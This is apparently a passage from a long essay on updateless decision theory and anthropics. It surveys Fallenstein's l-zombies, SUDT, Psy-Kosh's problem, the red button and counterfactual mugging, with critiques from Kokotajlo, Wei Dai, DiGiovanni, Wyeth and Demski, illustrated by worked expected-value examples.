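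A commenter objected that most complicated worlds don't look simple, so we should be enormously surprised to see so much order, and any theory that leads us to expect order has a big advantage. A possible answer in Garrabrant's dialogue is that you can't call an orderly world unlikely without a measure, and there isn't one. This removes the reason for surprise but doesn't explain the order.

Fallenstein disagreed with Garrabrant about how *much* less to care about disorderly worlds. If the measureless hypothesis is true, some version of you is about to hear a bell ring and a voice announce to everybody on Earth, "You do indeed live in a Tegmark IV multiverse without a measure." You could therefore act as though there is a real difference between existing and not existing until you hear the voice, or experience something equally disorderly, and then start acting on the measureless hypothesis.

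If you halve your concern for a world with every extra bit it takes to describe, this plan is silly. If the voice takes 100 bits to specify, worlds that contain it matter about 10³⁰ times less than the same worlds without it, and it is hardly worth getting things right there. But the plan seemed rather good to Fallenstein, who cared somewhat less about a world containing one strange event, but nowhere near 10³⁰ times less. Fallenstein also thought that if some things really exist more than others, a great deal depends on it, such as whether you experience tomorrow or get hit by a car today.

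An unlikely hypothesis can still determine what you should do, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose you are 90% sure of the measureless multiverse. Waiting for the voice loses you 10 units of value if you are right, and not waiting loses you 500 if you are wrong. The expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 from waiting and 0.1 × 500 = 50 from not waiting. You should therefore wait, even though that means acting on the hypothesis you think is probably false.

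The argument depends mostly on the figure of 500, and it is hard to say where such a number could come from, because a multiverse in which everything happens and a world in which existence is scarce have no obvious common unit of value. Fallenstein relied on intuition to compare them. However, Fallenstein's confidence in the measureless multiverse was far from extreme, so the argument doesn't rest on a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous payoff.

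One commenter asked what would happen if the voice said that you *don't* live in a Tegmark IV multiverse. That would also be a disorderly event, so you should presumably conclude that you do. Fallenstein agreed. The commenter's point was that the content of the message barely matters compared to the fact that there is one, and that a prank or a hallucination would be a much more likely explanation anyway.

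The argument gave Fallenstein a reason to keep working on l-zombies despite doubting that they exist. They might not exist if, for example, the notion of "all possible Turing machines" turned out to be contradictory, just as it turned out that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Some experiences that seem possible, such as the one with the pumpkins, might then not correspond to any computation.

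For the time being, Fallenstein tentatively chose to believe in the measureless multiverse while continuing to spend effort on the alternatives. Fallenstein was tempted to reuse the previous week's argument that only the beliefs of people who actually exist need to be right. But that argument favors believing in l-zombies only if you care more about those people being right than about people in simple worlds being right in a measureless multiverse, and Fallenstein wasn't sure of that preference.

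### Whether your values can rescue a theory

Daniel Kokotajlo had tried to believe in a measureless multiverse two years earlier, but gave up because of an argument that he now put to Fallenstein and Garrabrant in the comments on Fallenstein's post. He argued that whatever you believe about the world, you can pick values that make you act normally, so being able to do this in a measureless multiverse doesn't count in the theory's favor. For example, you might be convinced that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In a big enough universe, infinitely many copies of you live in solar systems with such a teapot, so you could declare that those copies matter most and go on acting as if the teapot were there.

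Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone really values simplicity in this way. He expected that if somebody proved that simple worlds objectively exist more, Garrabrant would be delighted and go back to valuing all worlds equally. Garrabrant replied that each world has only one weight, which is subjective for now. If an objective weight turned up, it would replace the subjective one, so nothing would be counted twice. This seems a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't help with the teapot, where Garrabrant conceded that no objective principle separates the two cases. He compared his position to morality. From his point of view, he said, killing really is bad and simple things really are more important, and neither would change if he changed his mind.

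Kokotajlo then asked what would happen if people disagreed about which worlds count as simple, and so about the result of an experiment in a giant particle collider. On Garrabrant's view this is an ethical disagreement, and the experiment can't resolve it. The side that seems to have lost can say that it must be in a more complicated world than the ones it cares most about, and that it never made a prediction. This looks like a serious problem, because physicists change their minds when an experiment goes against them, and it is hard to explain on Garrabrant's view what they have learned.

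In a comment on the same page, Wei Dai questioned whether we value simplicity. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that starts by giving more probability to whatever a shorter program can produce. Dai said the original case for it was only that these starting probabilities aren't too far from the correct ones, whatever those are, so the predictions converge with enough observations. Caring might work similarly, because a human brain holds a finite amount of information and so can't spread its concern over the multiverse in a way that differs too much from a simplicity weighting. An agent that cared strictly by simplicity would therefore look fairly reasonable to us while having the wrong values. Dai thought we would first need to understand what it means for a person to have certain values, or for those values to be the right ones.

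### Predictions without a world

*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), by the physicist Markus Müller, also doesn't start from a list of what exists, but it keeps the predictions that Garrabrant gave up. Müller proposes that the basic question for physics is what you should expect to observe next, rather than what is true of the world. His answer, roughly, is to assume that Solomonoff-style induction works everywhere, including where ordinary physics gives no answer.

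Müller introduces the problem with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world, and asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a former physicist, laughs and calls it a non-question, because the only facts are that there is a human being here now and that a computer will later run a simulation. Müller thinks the question has an answer, which is a probability that depends on the information that makes up the patient's "self" and on the structure of the simulation.

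Whether a computation is run matters much less in Müller's theory than it does for Fallenstein. Müller says that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it, and that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain with a full set of false memories that forms by chance out of random particles, however many there are. An l-zombie simulation with a hodgepodge of laws raises a similar worry. Müller's approach suggests a similar answer, because it doesn't base your expectations on how many minds might be having your thoughts.

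This avoids Kokotajlo's complaint, since the theory can be wrong. It predicts that observers will typically seem to live in an external world with simple, probabilistic laws, and we do seem to live in one. But anyone who already expects simple laws will make the same prediction. The claims that bear on l-zombies concern what a single observer will experience, which nobody else can check. Müller acknowledges this, and argues that if the public predictions succeed, that is evidence for the private ones. It is some evidence, but a theory on which the patient never wakes up could fit everything the doctor will ever see just as well.

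## Late February 2014 to the present: choices that settle whether you exist

In the first l-zombie post, Fallenstein postponed the problems in which your choice influences whether you come into existence. A follow-up, *SUDT*, set out a small formal model, and a second, posted on 28 February, used it to argue that the obvious ways of updating go badly wrong in such problems.

### The model

SUDT stands for Simple Updateless Decision Theory. Fallenstein called it a toy, meant to save people from extracting some simple arithmetic from the more complicated versions of UDT. A problem in SUDT consists of:

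- possible worlds ω, each with a prior probability P(ω)
- situations in which you might have to choose, with the actions open to you in each
- policies π, each of which assigns one action to every situation
- an outcome o(ω, π) for every combination of world and policy
- a utility u for every outcome, which is a number for how good it is

You choose the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(ω) × u(o(ω, π)),

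summed over all the possible worlds. Your observations never change the probabilities. They matter only because a policy can prescribe different actions in different situations.

A commenter pointed out that the model seems to assume that all coins land before anyone acts, and asked what happens if Omega tosses one because of something you did. You can handle this case by including the toss in the description of the world and letting it affect the outcome only if you do whatever prompts Omega to toss the coin.

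### A million people in separate rooms

Psy-Kosh's problem involves a million people and a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. In SUDT, it has a million and one possible worlds: one for heads, in which Omega questions everybody, and one for each person Omega might pick on tails. A policy specifies in advance how each of the million people would answer.

Suppose that k people would answer "tails". When k is at least 1, humanity is doomed if the coin lands heads, and its overall chance of survival is 0.999 × k/1,000,000. When k is 0, the chance is 0.001. The best policy is for everybody to answer "tails", which gives 0.999, but even 1,002 people answering "tails" would be slightly better than none.

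This doesn't explain what is wrong with the opposite argument. If Omega questions you, heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails, so it seems you should act on those odds. *Has anyone solved Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem?* posed an earlier version of the problem to LessWrong readers, with ten people and a fair coin. One person becomes a "decider" on heads and nine do on tails. If the deciders all say "yea", a charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way, and if they disagree it gets nothing.

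Before the toss, "yea" is worth $550 on average and "nay" is worth $700. But when you learn that you are a decider, tails becomes 90% likely, and "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. In the post, answering that UDT favors "nay" earned no points unless you also found the error in the second calculation.

In one helpful reply, an outsider makes the decision alone after opening a random door to see whether the person behind it is a decider. The outsider should say "yea" on finding a decider, for an expected $910, and "nay" otherwise, for $700. The two cases are equally likely, so the plan is worth $805. The ten people can't carry out this plan, because non-deciders don't get to say anything. Whenever you aren't a decider, somebody else is, and that person says "yea" for the same reason you would have. The policy "yea if I am a decider" therefore amounts to "yea whatever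 happens", which is worth $550.

Another commenter kept the 90% but divided the credit for each donation among the deciders:

- "Yea": 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110
- "Nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

These are a fifth of $550 and $700. Once you know you are a decider, having nine deciders on tails makes tails nine times as likely as heads, and dividing the credit by nine cancels this out. So if you update and share the credit, you make the same choices as somebody who never updated. Armstrong (2011) had already built a formal decision theory on beliefs about how different agents' decisions are linked.

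Fallenstein's own reason for not ignoring the worlds where Omega picked someone else was that even an l-zombie's answer matches that person's. Fallenstein thought the argument would be even stronger if every possible experience were real, so that there were no l-zombies. The argument also seems to work in another example from the post, which involves no l-zombies. Omega makes a million copies of you and puts them all in green rooms on heads, but only one in a green room on tails. Someone is in a green room either way, and Fallenstein still recommended "tails", so the link between the decisions matters most.

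### The red button

Omega put you into suspension in 2014 and has woken you in 2100. It hands you a box with a red button and explains that you have it because either humanity flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, you would have woken at the same time without a button.

Pressing it does nothing except hurt you. In Fallenstein's post, Omega tortures you for pressing it, but after a reader objected, Fallenstein agreed that losing a dollar would have made the point just as well.

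To compare the theories, suppose the two fates of humanity are equally likely, Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time, survival adds 1,000 to utility and pressing subtracts 1.

| Fate of humanity | Omega's prediction | Probability | If you would press | If you would refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishes | Right | 0.495 | 999, button | 1,000, no button |
| Flourishes | Wrong | 0.005 | 1,000, no button | 1,000, button |
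| Dies out | Right | 0.495 | 0, no button | 0, button |
| Dies out | Wrong | 0.005 | −1, button | 0, no button |

SUDT averages over all four rows. Pressing is worth 499.5 and refraining is worth 500, so you leave the button alone.

Fallenstein compared this with "naive Bayesian decision theory", or NBDT, which keeps only the rows where you have the button and rescales their probabilities. Those rows have a total probability of 0.5 under either policy, but they are different rows:

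- Press: (0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1) / 0.5 = 989
- Refrain: (0.005 × 1,000) / 0.5 = 10

NBDT therefore recommends pressing the button as if this would save humanity, even though humanity's chance of surviving is one half whatever you do. Your choice only affects whether Omega gives you the button in the good worlds or in the bad ones. Similarly, a surgeon who turns away the sickest patients gets a better success rate without saving any more people.

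Fallenstein's other candidate, "pseudo-Bayesian decision theory" or PBDT, treats updating as a matter of what you care about. It leaves the probabilities alone, but counts a world as worth 0 if the version of you making the decision isn't conscious there. Pressing is then worth 494.5 and refraining 5. These are NBDT's figures before dividing by 0.5, and the two theories agree whenever your chance of existing is the same under every policy. PBDT goes wrong here because it assigns no value to a flourishing humanity in worlds where you wake up without a button. Someone who had such values should press the button, but they would have to be indifferent even to a person who was exactly like them until five seconds ago. Fallenstein didn't think anyone has values like that.

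Another problem with PBDT is that its recommendation can change when you add the same number to every utility, which normally makes no difference. Suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press some button, and that the world is worth 5 with you in it and 3 without you. PBDT replaces the 3 with 0, compares 5 with 0, and recommends pressing. If you first subtract 10 from every utility, it compares −5 with 0 and recommends not pressing. SUDT would compare 5 with 3, or −5 with −7, and recommend pressing both times. Fallenstein found nothing in the ordinary idea of updating that determines how good it is not to exist.

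One might repair updating by ruling out a world only if *no* policy would put you in your present situation there. In every row of the table, the button appears under one policy or the other, so you would keep all four rows and refrain from pressing it. But Fallenstein found this fix ad hoc, because what you may rule out would depend on which actions are available to you.

Fallenstein concluded that updating is hopeless in general and that we should use SUDT, which gives the same answers as updating in ordinary problems. This seems too quick. A commenter asked whether the red button differs in principle from the "smoking lesion", a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, handles both problems. Its followers can update on having the button and still not press it, because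 pressing has a downside and no benefit. They would also refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging. So the red button is a good argument against NBDT and PBDT, but it doesn't show that you should make sacrifices for worlds you have ruled out. SUDT's inputs don't include the causal information that causal decision theory needs, which may be why Fallenstein knew of no better way to update within the model.

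### Caring less about worlds you aren't in

The commenter on *SUDT* who pointed out that you might not care about worlds you don't live in (probably the user drnickbone) had already suggested something like PBDT. Even SUDT tells people who don't care about those worlds to refuse the mugging, so the commenter thought SUDT needed an extra rule against selfish values, such as choosing as though you didn't know who you were.

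Fallenstein rejected such a rule, but conceded that the l-zombie argument is incomplete until it answers this reading of updating. Fallenstein appealed to the feeling of still caring as an l-zombie, but mainly replied that the reading fails when you can influence whether you exist, as with the red button.

Wei Dai asked about positions between being fully updateless and completely ceasing to care about the other world. In his example, Omega tosses a fair coin and offers $101 if it lands one way in return for $100 if it lands the other. A fully updateless person pays, for an expected gain of 50 cents. If you value a dollar in the other world at w times a dollar in this one, paying makes sense only if 101 × w is more than 100, so w must be above about 0.99. With Nesov's $10,000, the threshold is 0.01, and in Fallenstein's mugging with the 1-in-1,000 coin, it is about 0.001. Caring a little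 about the other world is therefore enough to justify Fallenstein's choice there, but it falls far short of being fully updateless.

Dai had a reason to take partial concern seriously, which was that humans seem to care more about themselves than about others. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, an earlier post, Dai described three ways to build an agent like that:

1. Its values depend on its own perceptions.
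2. Its values are fixed from the start and include a detailed description of the agent.
3. It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The first and third agents refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging, and would want to rewrite themselves if they expected one. Dai gave a simpler example in the comments. You are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, you want it to choose the two units, but if it is selfish, it will take the one for itself. The second agent doesn't have this problem, but humans aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

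An AI of the third kind would freeze its current values. A human might decide that the changes were a mistake and rewind them, but someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know which is right. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai still listed self-centered values as an open problem and was no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track.

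### Whether an earlier self can bind you

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that, given the chance before the toss, you should commit to paying. If you had no such chance, you should refuse to pay, because the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". Fallenstein held a similar position in 2010, which DiGiovanni cites.

In a separate essay, DiGiovanni goes further and treats your present and later selves as different decision-makers, following a view that Hedden (2015) calls time-slice rationality. Your earlier self can bind your later self if it has a way to, but an intention alone doesn't create an obligation. Suppose a driver rescues you from the desert because he predicts that you will pay him once you reach the city. DiGiovanni compares you in the city to your mother, who is also there and wants you alive as much as you do.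 If the harmless driver told her to burn $5, she would have no reason to, because you are already safe.

On this view, even people who find updatelessness useful should be careful about how far they extend it. You can want to bind your future self, but nobody "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist" and wanted to bind you.

In the comments on the earlier post, Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if hardly anybody will do it, since most future minds will presumably descend from minds that made themselves updateless. DiGiovanni replied that predecessors had bound those minds but not us. Dai then asked DiGiovanni to imagine resolving to become updateless some day, from the standpoint of 2024. Dai asked why, when that day came, DiGiovanni wouldn't go back further and honor the resolution that a 15-year-old DiGiovanni would have made, had the idea come up.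 DiGiovanni saw no mistake there to correct.

DiGiovanni's argument relies on the later self knowing how things turned out. Fallenstein argued in 2014 that an l-zombie would be just as sure of the outcome. DiGiovanni doesn't discuss l-zombies, but gives a possible answer in the same comments, which describe agents as physical configurations of stuff and deny that DiGiovanni is the same agent as other configurations that reason alike. If that is what agents are, an l-zombie never decides anything, and Omega's prediction of you is only a fact about Omega. Much of the disagreement then depends on whether "you" refers to a computation or to a particular thing that carries it out.

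However, updating has an awkward consequence for DiGiovanni, who favors evidential decision theory (EDT). Under EDT, you take the action that would be the best news. If you are holding the red button, pressing it is excellent news about humanity, and the calculation gives 989 against 10, the same as under NBDT. DiGiovanni admits that managing the news about one's own existence is counterintuitive, but thinks it is no worse than what EDT already recommends in other problems.

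*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a newer defense of updatelessness, concedes that paying up may not be "rational" in the usual sense. It proposes that you promise now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and later keep the promise out of loyalty to your past self. The hardest test is a version of a problem by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up, and the left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right box if you saw one. Otherwise, it would have left the box empty. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

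If you choose a policy in advance, taking the left box is better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning up glitter, but it is still a horrible thing to do when you can see the bomb. Omega almost never leaves a bomb in the left box for someone who would take that box, so in Fallenstein's terms, the version of that person who sees a bomb there is almost always an l-zombie. The essay doesn't use the term, but a footnote quotes Paul Christiano wondering whether the other worlds are the unreal ones or "if it's us who don't exist".

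Loyalty seems a good explanation of why someone might pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging. It is less convincing for the purple star, because no past self of yours ever lacked the relevant information, so you would have to be loyal to somebody who never existed.

### Which beliefs to start from

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects to choosing from a standpoint before you existed, because there you know only what pure reason can tell you about the universe. Ordinary agents can recover from bad starting beliefs by learning, but an agent that keeps judging its policies by those beliefs may repeat the same mistake forever.

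With Nesov's amounts, a small mistake in your prior can make paying look worthwhile. Suppose your prior gives a 2% chance to the world where Omega hands out $10,000, but that world was never possible. Paying still looks worth 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102, and no later evidence will change the calculation. Abram Demski, who defends UDT, describes a similarly uncomfortable case in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. Omega comes back a week after the first mugging and asks for money again because of the same coin toss. By your prior, the second payment is as good a deal as the first. If Omega came every week for a year, you would pay $5,200 over a single toss that you knew from the start you had lost.

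Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide what to commit to. Such an agent would do about as well as UDT on problems it could anticipate, and would turn down the purple-star mugging. Wyeth admits that the agent could have the same trouble as UDT if it started rewriting itself as soon as it was created, when it still knew almost nothing.

Demski had earlier suggested treating different kinds of updatelessness separately. In the cases that *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls "all-upside", ignoring some of what you know helps you in your actual situation. For example, an agent can do better by not working out what a weaker predictor has predicted about it. The counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because one possible self pays and another benefits. Demski thought there might be good general guarantees for all-upside cases, while mixed-upside cases would need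 messier compromises.

Demski's more recent *Coherent Care* is about when it is fair to judge a decision theory by a given problem. One standard lets Omega imagine you seeing something that never happens, and UDT does best under it. A stricter standard requires the imagined version of you to have accurate beliefs, so that version must know it might be imaginary. An l-zombie that is certain it exists would fail this standard, and a version of you that met it could have a reason to pay even after updating.

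The essay favors UDT overall, but it allows for refusing to pay Omega. Demski suggests that an agent's different decisions should serve a shared purpose, which can be to do well in the real world, whichever one that turns out to be. Learning the result of Omega's coin toss is then part of learning what you care about, and you may keep your $100. If you are already certain of what you care about in every possible world, you should be fully updateless. Demski says this picture isn't completely worked out.
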